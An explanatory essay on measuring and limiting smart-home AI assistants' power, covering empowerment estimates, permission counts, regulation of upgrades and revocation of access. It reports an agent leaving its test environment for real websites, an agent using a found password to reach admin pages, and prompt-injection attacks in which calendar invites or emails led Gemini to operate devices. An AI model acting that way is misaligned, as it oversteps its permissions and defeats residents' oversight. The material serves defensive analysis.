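The assistant has no control over where the door ends up. The door will be open half the time whether or not the assistant presses the button, so the mutual information is zero. If the household lets the assistant read the door's position, it can leave the door open or closed as it chooses, which gives it 1 bit of control. If the position sensor is right only 90% of the time, the assistant has 0.53 bits, as with the unreliable switch. In this example, each bit of information about the door gives the assistant one bit of control over it.

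Permission systems tend to treat reading as much safer than acting, but here the assistant gains control through permission to read. A household should check what the program could do with the information before granting that permission. The blind assistant's score of zero doesn't mean it is safe either, because pressing the button at random would still leave the garage open half the time.

Klyubin and colleagues mostly left this effect out. In their basic definition, the agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance, without observing what happens along the way. They acknowledge in a footnote that knowing the state of the channel may increase its capacity. They based their picture of the loop between sensing and acting partly on two papers by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control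 systems* (2004). The 2004 paper leaves for later work any system with many interacting components and any controller with memory or the ability to learn, and a house with an assistant has both.

### Estimating an assistant's influence

Counting outcomes works for a lamp, but an assistant can write any sentence, and much of what it observes is text. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, describe channel capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute" even for simpler agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate a related quantity from text logs. They call it EELMA, and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It works roughly as follows:

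1. The researchers record many runs of an agent, noting what it observed and what it did at each step.
2. For each step, they pick a later observation from the same run. The number of steps ahead is random, with nearer ones more likely.
3. A language model converts the text into short lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation come out similar.
4. Two predictors learn to pick the real later observation out of a set that includes observations from other runs. One sees only the current observation, and the other also sees the agent's action.
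5. The average difference between the two predictors' scores is the estimate. It shows how much the action revealed about the future beyond what the situation had already revealed.

The result, "effective empowerment", measures what the agent does in practice instead of the most it could do, so it is a poor guide to rare actions. Suppose an assistant can open the front door at any time but does so only one time in a hundred. The capacity is 1 bit, but the effective figure is at most 0.08 bits. An assistant that always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero, even if it opens the door to anybody who knocks. The estimate needs agents whose behavior varies, which is why Song and colleagues gave theirs many different goals.

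The researchers first tested EELMA on text versions of two games, moving around a grid of boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 is perfect agreement. When another model reworded the grid's descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counted each wording as a separate state. Agents with higher scores tended to do better at the games. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.

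The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Song and colleagues compared four language models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. This was still better than five simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were, the best of which reached 0.16.

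On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, EELMA ranked three sizes of one model in the expected order on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted that variety as influence. A home assistant could likewise score highly by issuing invalid commands that change nothing in the house.

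Another anomaly is more encouraging for limiting agents. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the imitation Reddit site but had a fairly high score. In 43 of 106 runs, it had left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the high score as inflated because the agent wasn't completing its tasks. But the score arguably worked as a measure of power, because the agent had reached websites it wasn't supposed to.

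### What happens when an agent logs in

Song and colleagues also tested whether the score changes with access rights. They turned off automatic login for the shopping site's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did.

When scores were averaged by run, typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. For passwords alone, the scores were 0.15 and −0.11. The difference for usernames was too uncertain to support a conclusion, since the agent had typed only 22 invalid ones.

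The score rose because the agent's actions had more influence on what happened next, even though nobody had labelled the logins as important. An early plan for the project, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, written at the research training programme MATS, had predicted that an agent would score higher after gaining system privileges, even if nobody had thought to watch for it. A household could use such a score to notice that its assistant had acquired the lock's entry code, without having to list entry codes in advance.

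The login test covers one agent on one site, and turning its difference between averages into an alarm would require a threshold that harmless actions rarely cross. The score also reflects only access that the agent manages to use. GPT-4o-mini could have read the same password page, but it never logged in, so its score would not have jumped to show that the password was accessible. A household would want to know that whether or not the agent logged in.

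Song and colleagues note that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. If an assistant persuaded a resident to open the door, empowerment would not count that influence.

### The power people keep

Reducing a device's power does not necessarily give the residents more. If the front-door lock stops responding to anyone, both the assistant and the residents lose control of it. A device can also take control away from residents by acting on the same things they do, as when a thermostat keeps changing back after a resident resets it. Shah and colleagues treat each agent's actions as interference that reduces the others' empowerment. They simulated two mechanically linked agents, each trying to maximise its own empowerment, and found that one came to dominate when their strengths were unequal, whereas agents of similar strength cooperated.

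Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a different measure for people. Individual power, which Heitzig had proposed with Ram Potham, starts from a list of N goals that a person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, which the formula can reduce for delay. Then

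individual power = log₂ [C(1)^ζ + C(2)^ζ + … + C(N)^ζ].

An exponent ζ (zeta) above 1 gives extra weight to goals that the person can achieve reliably. If ζ is 2, a goal that the person is sure to achieve adds 1 to the sum, and a goal with a 50% chance adds only 0.25.

Suppose a resident might want to do any of four things this evening: warm the living room, turn off the camera, let in a friend or switch off the lamp. Each would work 90% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, and the resident has about 1.7 bits of power. If a change to the settings takes away control of the heating and the camera, the sum halves to 1.62 and the resident loses exactly 1 bit, leaving about 0.7. The resident would also lose about 1 bit if all four goals remained possible but each worked only 64% of the time.

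This measure is closer to what a household cares about than empowerment is, but it still doesn't account for stakes. It treats all goals equally, so losing the lamp counts as much as losing the door. Whoever writes the list can change the result by leaving out an important goal or dividing a trivial one into five. The probabilities are also hypothetical, because they include goals the resident doesn't currently have. To calculate them, a device needs a model of how that person would behave, and errors in the model can make the probabilities wrong.

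A household also needs a separate figure for each resident. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint by Claire Yang and others in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the simulated environments. In the house, the bystander could be the resident without a login.

### Influence that doesn't get people what they want

Some researchers have proposed building assistants that maximise their users' empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show what could go wrong by placing several quantities in order:

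B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ the person's empowerment.

B is a minimum calculated from individual power. Goal revelation is how much an observer who saw everything that happened would learn about the person's goal. Directed information is how much the person's actual actions influenced events. Empowerment is the most that any pattern of behaviour could have influenced events, where each action may depend on what the person has seen so far.

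In the example with four goals, B is about 1.0 bit out of a possible 2, assuming the goals are mutually exclusive and equally likely. After the resident loses two of them, B falls to 0.08 bits. High individual power therefore guarantees some goal revelation, which requires some empowerment. But empowerment doesn't guarantee goal revelation, nor does goal revelation guarantee high individual power, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of each case.

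In the first, a person has four goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven unrelated switches, or wait, at each step. That gives eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment in total. A second assistant freezes the switches but lets the person reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the useless switches instead of the goals. In a house, that could mean letting residents change the colour of the lamps as often as they like but not letting them change the heating.

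The second failure concerns goal revelation. Suppose a person has two possible goals and achieves either one 90% of the time, and an observer learns 0.9 bits about which one they wanted. If somebody swaps the controls, so that trying to warm the room cools it and vice versa, the observer still learns 0.9 bits because the result identifies the goal just as well. But the person never gets what they want, and B falls from 0.53 bits to zero. A real resident might learn within a day to press the opposite button. The example assumes that they don't, so it fits controls that keep changing better than a single swap.

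Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 randomly generated situations. The order held in all of them, as expected from the proof, but empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best situation in only 57.8% of comparisons. The simulations had no useless switches or swapped controls, so agreement could be worse in practice. The paper is a preprint, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the language model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under one author's direction. The main proofs are short and use standard inequalities, so they are fairly easy to check.

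### What interaction logs can show

Individual power depends on what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, which no log records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another minimum for goal revelation that uses only two averages. P is the share of occasions on which the person achieved the goal they were pursuing. K is the average number of goals on the list that came true, intended or not. If q = K ÷ N, then

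goal revelation ≥ P × log₂(P ÷ q) + (1 − P) × log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (1 − q)].

The right-hand side compares how often people get what they want with how often it would happen by chance. Suppose there are four goals and an average of 1.2 come true each time, so q is 0.3.

| Occasions on which the resident got what they wanted | Minimum goal revelation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.15 bits |
| 60% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0 |
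| 0% | 0.51 bits |

The last row shows the swapped-controls problem again. A house that never does what its resident wants scores higher than one that does so 60% of the time. Anyone using this number must also check whether P is above or below q, and once they have P, it is probably more useful on its own. Most people would understand "the house did what I wanted nine times out of ten" better than 1.15 bits.

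Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the minimum to monitor how much power people retain, and warn against training a system to maximise it, since that would corrupt the measurement. In a home, getting the data is harder. Logs record commands, but somebody also has to record what the resident wanted each time and whether it happened. If a resident has given up asking for more heat, the log shows no failed request, so P can improve while the resident loses power.

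### Counts for a real home

Without any information theory, a household can already count the permissions a program holds but doesn't use, the devices it can affect, and the physical actions it takes without asking. This table gives invented figures for a house where one rule unlocks the front door when the hall lamp comes on.

| Program | Commands allowed | Unused in the past month | Devices it can affect | Actions per week without asking | Can it open the front door without asking? |
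|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating schedule | 2 | 0 | 1 | 140 | No |
| Hall-lamp timer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | Yes, through the lamp rule |
| Battery monitor | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | Yes, directly |
| Assistant | 20 | 12 | 5 | 60 | Yes, through the lamp rule |

Counting the commands a program can issue but doesn't use can identify excess power, such as a battery monitor's ability to control devices when it has no reason to control anything. Fernandes and colleagues made this type of count for SmartThings apps. It is best to count individual commands, because merging nine permissions into one bundle would reduce the number of permissions without reducing the program's power. A month of observation may be too short, since a program that shuts off the boiler when the smoke alarm sounds might not use that command for years.

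To count the devices a program can affect, the household can draw an arrow from the program to each device it controls, and from each device to any other that a rule makes it trigger, then count every device the arrows lead to. This gives the lamp timer a count of two. The assistant in the table needs approval to command the lock directly, but it can trigger the lock without approval by turning on the hall lamp. The drawing will miss connections through the physical world, such as a heater that warms a thermostat, unless somebody adds them.

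The number of actions a program takes without asking is the easiest measure to collect if the platform keeps a log, but it is also the easiest to misread. The heating schedule has the highest count because it turns the burner on and off all week, as intended. A sudden change in a program's count is more informative than the size of the count.

Like bits, the three counts don't measure how serious an action is, but the last column accounts for this because it covers one serious action. A household could make a similar column for each of the few actions it most wants to prevent, such as switching on the oven or silencing the alarm, and list every program that could take that action without approval. The result is a short list of programs rather than a score, and it shows which permission or rule to remove.

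Of the formal measures, empowerment in bits is easy to calculate for a single lamp or valve, but it gives the wrong ranking. EELMA has not been tested in a home. It would need hundreds of recorded runs in which the assistant pursued varied goals, preferably somewhere it could do no damage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such records can raise privacy concerns. In a home, it would mean keeping a detailed log of the residents' lives to limit what the assistant can do.

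Individual power is practical to measure because each resident can attempt the same four tasks without help: turn down the heating, switch off the camera, open the front door with the assistant unplugged, and cancel an automation. Ten attempts at a task give only a rough probability, since nine successes are consistent with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%. But the large differences in a household are usually between always succeeding and never succeeding. If the owner can do all four tasks and the resident without a login can do only two, the owner has 2 bits of power and the other resident has 1. The test also shows which tasks account for the difference, and a second login might be enough to remove it.

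## What happens to the limits when the device improves

Any measurement of a device's power describes the device on the day somebody took it. If the company behind the kitchen assistant replaces its language model overnight, the owner will find the same list of permissions in the morning, but the assistant may be able to achieve much more with them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A household sets a limit for a device that can do certain things and not others.
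2. The device's capability can change while the limit stays the same.
3. What a permission lets a device achieve depends on the device's capability.
4. So a fixed permission does not fix the device's power.

Suppose a resident gave the assistant access to the porch camera so that it could show the picture on a kitchen screen. In June 2026, Google's release notes announced that its new home assistant could search live camera video by voice. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists sample questions such as when the dog went outside and what happened in the home today. The same access can now provide a summary of everyone's comings and goings. The feature needs a paid plan and a setting on the camera, so there is some notice of the change. Household managers can also restrict searches of past video to people whose voices the assistant recognises, but only if they know the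 setting exists.

In Song and colleagues' login test, both models could read the password, but only the stronger one used it. This gives the third premise some support.

The effect is largest for tasks with many steps. Suppose a task fails if any of its commands is wrong, and the assistant gets each command right with probability r. It then completes a task of n commands with probability rⁿ.

| Commands in the task | 90% right per command | 99% right per command | 99.9% right per command |
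|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 97% |

The permissions are the same in every column. With the weakest assistant, the household hardly needed a rule about 30-step plans, because almost none would have worked. With the middle one, about three in four succeed. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the assistant never corrects them, so real figures would differ. But a more capable assistant is more likely to complete any long plan, including one that began with a misunderstanding or a stranger's message.

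### Do better devices deserve wider limits?

A household can often loosen a device's limits as the device improves, because a better device makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an update raises the accuracy of the front-door lock's face recognition from 99% to 99.98%. With the earlier figures of 500 units of harm for a wrong opening and 0.2 for a question, the expected harm of opening without asking falls from 5 units to 0.1. This is less than the harm of a question, so under Horvitz's rule the lock no longer needs to ask.

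Suppose the same update also lets the lock accept commands from the assistant, and one opening in a thousand results from a command that no resident meant to give. The total error rate is then 0.12%, and the expected harm is 0.6 units, compared with 0.2 for asking. The update makes the lock better at recognising faces but also adds a new source of error. Better accuracy at a task is a good reason to widen the limits on that task, but not on other functions added in the same update.

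A good record also applies only to the software that produced it. If the maker replaces the recognition software every six months, the count of faultless openings starts again each time and never gets much past 1,800 of the 7,500 that the household needed. But the Rome model's trust score would count the old software's successes as the new software's.

People may also use a better device more. Amazon (2026) says customers talk to its new Alexa two to three times more and ask it to do more complex things. If an assistant makes half as many mistakes per request but handles three times as many requests, the household gets 50% more mistakes in total. Amazon's statement is promotional and gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether total mistakes have risen.

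### Limits that hold however clever the device is

A stronger objection is that some limits, such as the boiler's thermal cut-out, have nothing to do with intelligence. The third premise is false for these limits, so the conclusion has to be narrower. A fixed permission does not keep a device's power constant when the device's own lack of skill was part of what limited it.

The household's limits can be sorted by that test, though a few fall in between.

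| Limit | Does it depend on the device's capability? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal cut-out in the burner's circuit | No | Rewiring |
| Motor that can push the bolt shut but not draw it back | No | A different motor |
| Router rule that keeps the camera off the internet | Slightly | Another route out, such as a device that passes on its messages |
| Rule outside the assistant that refuses the unlock command | Slightly | An indirect route, such as the hall lamp |
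| Maximum temperature stored in the thermostat's settings | Yes, if the assistant can change settings | An assistant that finds the setting |
| Permission to read the camera or the calendar | Yes | Better inference from the same data |
| Approval on the owner's phone | Yes | More requests, or more convincing ones |
| Training that teaches the assistant to refuse strangers | Yes | A new model with different training |
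| No rule, because the device can't do it | Entirely | The first update that lets it |

The limits in the two rows marked "slightly" stop direct attempts to break them, however capable the device becomes. But a more capable device is better at finding ways around these limits, so their effectiveness depends on how thoroughly someone has checked for workarounds.

When an owner approves plans by phone, the assistant usually writes the request, so it can influence the decision. If a new model explains its plans more persuasively, the owner may refuse fewer of them, even if the plans are no better and the approval setting hasn't changed.

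The bottom row is the easiest to miss because a limit that nobody wrote down doesn't appear in any list of settings. A household could find some of these gaps by asking what it would forbid each device to do if the device could do anything its hardware allows. If the porch camera has a microphone, it can hear conversations, so before the software makes it possible to search them, the household should decide whether anyone may.

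### Three ways to gain power

Devices gain power by different routes, and each route leaves different traces.

The most visible kind of improvement is an update that adds functions. El Español's *Ya es oficial* (2026) reports that Google's April 2026 release gave its assistant finer control over appliances, letting users request a specific humidity level from a dehumidifier or tell an oven to start preheating. A household that had already connected its oven should have reconsidered the connection then. At least an update like this usually comes with a version number and a list of changes.

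A company can also put a stronger model behind the same account without changing the device. Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026) quotes Amazon's Daniel Rausch as saying that 97% of the devices the company has ever shipped can support its new assistant. Amazon has sold more than 600 million devices. A router probably wouldn't detect the change, because the device can keep contacting the same company's servers. Its list of contacts under RFC 8520 would still be accurate but would contain no information about the new model.

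The remaining way for a device to gain power is through a new connection. Amazon's October 2026 version of its small speaker, the Echo Dot, is the first to include a smart-home hub, which lets Alexa connect to thousands of compatible lights, locks and thermostats "right out of the box". Someone who replaces an old speaker with this one might think they are just buying better sound, but the new speaker may be able to command the lock even though neither the lock nor its settings have changed. The house in this example has six devices and therefore 15 pairs that could affect each other, and a seventh device would add six more pairs. No single maker is responsible for checking them all, and separate records for each device wouldn't show them.

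Companies often combine the three. Google said in its launch statement that its new assistant would replace the old one on speakers and displays and upgrade cameras and doorbells.

### Replacing the old voice assistants

In the largest change of this kind, Amazon and Google are already replacing their voice assistants, which mostly matched speech to known commands, with assistants built on language models.

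Amazon's version, Alexa+, had been in testing since February 2025, and on 4 February 2026 the company began opening it to all US Prime subscribers, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). It uses AI models from Amazon and Anthropic. Besides controlling smart-home products and working with Amazon's Ring cameras, it can order food, book rides and schedule home repairs. By October, Amazon claimed "hundreds of millions" of customers for what it calls the new Alexa experiences.

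Some of those customers did not choose the upgrade to Alexa+. Thubron, in *Amazon Prime members are being auto-upgraded to Alexa+*, quotes Amazon's notice to subscribers saying it would update the devices registered to their accounts. The upgrade required no action from users. One person complained online that they woke up to the new assistant after repeatedly refusing it. Forum complaints can't show how common this was. Users could return to the old assistant with a single spoken command.

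Google is replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays with Gemini for Home. It announced Gemini for Home in August 2025, started with early access in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and extended this to 16 more countries in April 2026. Google has since scheduled the old Assistant's shutdown to begin on 2 August 2027, and ID.nl's *Google vervangt Assistant door Gemini* reports that the company intends to finish it by the end of that month. Users have to accept the new functions and terms themselves, and will be unable to use their speakers until they do.

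Amazon made the change automatically but lets users reverse it, while Google asks for agreement first and does not let users switch back. Under Google's terms, the whole home switches at once. Devices added later use the new assistant if they are compatible, and devices that become compatible later switch automatically. One person's agreement therefore covers everyone who lives there and some devices the household has not bought yet. Agreement given under threat of losing the speaker is also weak evidence that the household has thought about what the new assistant may do.

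The new assistants are not better at everything. El Español notes that Gemini at first lacked functions that the old assistant had gained over the years. Grush (2026) writes in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* that the experience was rocky at first but much better after the late November updates. One of his cheap smart plugs stopped working. An upgrade can break a useful automation while adding a new ability, so households also need to repeat their old tests of what works.

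### Locks last longer than assistants

Households replace their locks much less often than companies replace their software. Suppose a front-door lock stays in place for ten years. When the owner installs it, they decide which programs may command it, with that year's assistant in mind.

A smart speaker's hardware can be much older than its software. Heute's *Google beendet Assistant* reports that Google speakers from 2016 should support the new assistant, and Grush confirms that it is available for the original Google Home. In a kitchen with one of these speakers, the hardware is ten years old, while the software that interprets requests is about one year old and noticeably different from what it was a month earlier. Amazon took a year to go from the first tests of Alexa+ to offering it to every Prime member in the United States. If assistants changed this much every two years, the lock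 would work under five successive assistants during its life.

That rate is an assumption, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. It covers speakers, which depend on remote computers for most of their abilities, and it comes from one product replacement, not a measured rate of improvement. Old hardware still sets some limits. The original Google Home can't run Gemini Live, the feature for longer spoken conversations, and when Grush upgraded his household, his JBL and Lenovo displays stayed on the old assistant.

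People can gain new ways to control a lock even if its own software never changes. Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces de Google en 2027* (2026) reports that Google will close its Nest app on 25 January 2027 and support the existing devices, including the Nest x Yale lock, in the Google Home app. Residents will then be able to lock the door from a television or a watch. Existing settings move over automatically, according to ID.nl, and Gemini can help write automations in the Home app. The automatic transfer saves work, but settings chosen for the old app will then apply in a system with more ways to act on them. The move is a good time to check whether any automation is allowed to open the door.

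### When outside text operates the house

*Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, shows how an ordinary permission, such as calendar access, can become dangerous when the software improves. An assistant that only reads the calendar aloud can do little harm with that access. If the assistant is a language model that also controls devices, whoever sent a calendar entry may be able to operate those devices through prompt injection.

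*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes 14 attacks on Gemini through the web, a mobile app and Google Assistant. In each case the harmful text reached the assistant from outside, in an invitation, an email or a shared document. Some of the attacks affected the user's physical surroundings. The researchers assessed the risks to users with a method adapted from car security, and rated 73% of the risks they analysed as high or critical.

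The demonstration used products that were in public use, which makes it stronger evidence than a test on a simulated house. But it predates most of the Gemini for Home rollout, so it can't show how often such an attack would work today. The demonstration matters here because both permissions were reasonable separately. Residents want an assistant to read their calendar and to turn on the lights, and the danger came from software flexible enough to connect the two.

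Heute describes the old Google Assistant as dependent on precise voice commands. This made it frustrating to use, but also unlikely to treat a sentence in an email as a command. A household that switches to a language model loses this accidental protection and needs a deliberate one, such as SEAgent's check on where a request came from. That check would depend much less on which model the company installs next.

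### What European law requires after an upgrade

A law can require a product to be checked again when it changes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for connected products that contain software. Makers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

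The key term is "substantial modification". It means a change, after the product first goes on the market, that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the intended purpose covered by its assessment. The Act's introductory text applies this to software:

- A security fix that lowers the risk and leaves the purpose alone is not a substantial modification.
- New icons, languages or visual improvements generally don't count either.
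- A feature update counts if it changes the product's functions or performance and also raises the security risk, changes the nature of the hazard, or gives the product a purpose that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.

After a substantial modification, the maker must verify that the product still complies and, where applicable, put it through a new assessment. Smart door locks must go through a stricter assessment than ordinary products because a weakness in a lock can endanger people.

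Suppose a household buys a kitchen assistant in 2028, and a year later the maker lets it write automations that open doors. This would probably be a substantial modification, since it adds a function and gives attackers more to target. A new model that only interprets the same requests better is harder to classify. It may resist some attacks and be vulnerable to others, so the maker would have to judge whether the overall risk had gone up, while having a commercial interest in the answer.

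It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model that runs outside the device. The Act covers remote computing if the product needs it to perform a function and the maker developed it or took responsibility for its development. A speaker that can't answer without its maker's model seems to meet this test. But Alexa+ also uses models from another company, and the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility. Whether the Act covers those models could depend on the contract between the two companies.

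Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which discusses the European Commission's draft guidance, explains that products on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the Act only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Google plans to finish retiring its old assistant by 31 August 2027, more than three months earlier, so the switch to Gemini would not trigger a new assessment of existing speakers, but a later upgrade might. The Commission adopted its final guidance on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently.

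The Act also sets a support period, during which the maker must handle security weaknesses effectively. This period is generally at least five years, but Linklaters notes that the draft guidance did not treat five years as right for every product. A lock used for ten years needs a longer one, because a maker that stopped after five would leave it without fixes for half its life.

A household may not be able to keep a supported device as it was. After a substantial modification of a software product, the Act lets the maker provide security updates for only the newest version, as long as users can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for new equipment. A resident who prefers the older, less capable assistant might then have to accept the new abilities or go without security fixes.

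None of these rules requires the residents' approval. The maker, and sometimes an outside assessor, checks the product's security but not the household's permissions. When an owner links the assistant to the lock, neither maker has modified its product, so the new connection probably triggers no assessment. The Act also covers only cybersecurity and leaves other dangers to other product-safety laws. It clearly covers an assistant that opens the door because of a planted message, but it may not cover one that simply misunderstands a resident.

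### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application each time. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), and the current version dates from August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

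Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain: the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The kitchen assistant doesn't need one, because the guidance covers medical devices and turning up a boiler is not a medical function. A maker or a home-assistant regulator could still borrow the idea. A plan for the assistant might look like this:

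1. **Intended change:** the assistant will understand more ways of asking for heating and lighting. It will not gain any new command over the lock.
2. **Method:** before each release, the maker runs 7,500 recorded household requests, including misleading messages, and withholds the release if any of them leads the assistant to try to open the door.
3. **Effects:** the maker estimates what a wrong heating command could do in an empty house or during a frost, and explains which other limits would contain it.

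Under such a plan, an update that helped the device understand heating requests better could be installed without another approval. An update that let it open the door for a recognised face would fall outside the plan and need a new one. Passing all 7,500 tests would be good evidence only of how the device handles requests like those tested.

The method works best when the maker can describe a change before making it. This may be realistic for software that reads one kind of medical scan, but it is much less so for a general language model, whose new abilities can surprise the company that trained it. A plan that said only "the assistant will become more helpful" would authorise nearly anything, and an attempt to list every new ability would be out of date by the time somebody approved it.

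For a home assistant, it would be more practical to list what an upgrade must not change. The maker could commit to keeping the lock's commands, the approval step and the limits on camera searches the same, and test each new model against them before release. The company could then change the model as often as it liked, but any change to how the assistant controls the door would need a new decision by the residents.

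## How power is taken back

Revocation means withdrawing a permission or a degree of autonomy that somebody granted earlier. Residents may want to do this after an upgrade, if they would never have trusted the upgraded device on the same terms. They may also have more ordinary reasons, such as a plumber finishing a job, a couple separating, or a tenant moving out. Revoking a permission tends to be harder than granting it, because the withdrawal has to reach every machine that still acts on the old permission.

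### The silence of the chips

An early proposal for taking power back was to let people deactivate the RFID tags in their own belongings. Shops attach these tags to goods, and a tag can keep responding to radio readers after the customer takes the goods home. In 2009, Bernard Benhamou, a French specialist in internet policy, described deactivating tags as a right to the "silence of the chips".

In *The “silence of the chips” concept*, Rizza and Draetta (2014) defended letting people turn a tag off and back on. Until then, they wrote, the only technical protection was to "kill" a tag by destroying it after the sale. That protects the buyer but also ends any later service that relies on the tag, such as a fridge that reads the labels on food. With reversible deactivation, buyers would know the tag was there and could decide when it was useful.

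If the owner can switch a tag back on, a shop or a stranger may be able to do it too, a risk that destroying the tag avoids. A silent tag looks the same as an active one, so the owner would need some way to check that it is still off.

Critics called the concept obsolete, arguing that nobody can erase digital traces and that people now publish data about themselves every day. They proposed changing the legal concept of privacy and helping people adapt. The critics have a point about data that a tag has already sent, but it doesn't follow that the tag should keep sending more.

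A European action plan for the Internet of Things adopted the phrase, and Benhamou was still working on the subject in 2021, when he coordinated Institut de la Souveraineté Numérique's *Internet des objets & souveraineté numérique*. But a switch based on the idea didn't become standard on connected products. *Synthesizing Smart Home Privacy Protection Mechanisms Across Academic Proposals and Commercial Documentations* (2025) reviewed manufacturers' documentation for 86 products. Only 25 products had documented software switches for functions that generate data, such as a microphone, and seven processed data mainly in the home. Digital Freedom Fund's *The "right to disconnect"* considers a broader proposal, which would give buyers of connected products a right to offline alternatives.

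Silencing a tag works because a tag only reports, so nothing else in the house changes when it stops. A lock or a boiler also acts, so its owner has to decide how much of its power to act should be taken away and what it should do afterward.

### Five forms of revocation

Suppose the owner no longer trusts the kitchen assistant with the front door. The owner could respond in several ways, from mild to drastic.

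| Form | What the owner does | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing autonomy | Makes the assistant ask before each opening | The assistant can open the door with approval |
| Withdrawing a permission | Removes the assistant's permission to unlock | The assistant can lock the door and run the boiler |
| Letting a permission expire | Nothing, because the permission has an end time | Everything, until that time |
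| Cutting the connection | Blocks the lock from the network | The lock's own rules, its keypad and the key |
| Disabling the device | Takes out the battery that drives the motor | The key |

Narrowing autonomy is the easiest way to take back power to live with, but it protects the house only if the owner reads the requests. Expiry is the only way that works when everybody forgets about it. A permission for the plumber that ends at four o'clock needs no further attention, whereas the permissions in Sharma and Grossman's system last until somebody removes them.

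Cutting the connection blocks new commands from outside, including those that would limit the device further. If the owner disconnects the lock and then removes a former lodger in the app, the removal never reaches the lock, and the lodger's entry code may keep working. The owner should remove the lodger and try the old code at the door before disconnecting the lock. Disabling the device avoids this problem but stops everything else the device does. Some makers can also disable a device remotely.

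### Tokens, lists and notices

Many systems represent a permission as an access token, a digital pass that a server issues to a program or a phone. The holder presents the token to the device, which checks that it is genuine and hasn't expired. The device can sometimes do this without contacting the server, so a phone can open a lock during an internet outage. This also makes the token hard to take back, because the server can refuse to issue another one, but the old one still works until it expires.

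The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly. This works well for devices that are always online, because they can fetch a new token when they need one. *RFC 9770* (Tiloca, Palombini and colleagues, June 2025), an internet standard, covers devices that have little computing power and connect only now and then, so they need longer-lived tokens. But a household may want to end a token early, for instance because an intruder has taken over a device, the owner has retired it, or the rules on who may use it have changed.

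Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The server issues a token. The server, the holder and the device each compute the same short code from it, called a hash, which identifies the token.
2. When somebody revokes the token, the server adds its hash to a revocation list.
3. The device learns of the change in one of two ways. It can ask for the list at regular intervals, or it can subscribe and receive a notice whenever the part of the list that concerns it changes.
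4. The device deletes the matching token and refuses anyone who presents it.
5. When the token's original end time arrives, the server takes the hash off the list, because the token would no longer work anyway.

The last step keeps the list short enough for a device with little memory. Tiloca and colleagues advise against very long-lived tokens partly because every revoked token stays on the list until it expires. The lock receives only the entries for its own tokens, while an administrator can read the whole list.

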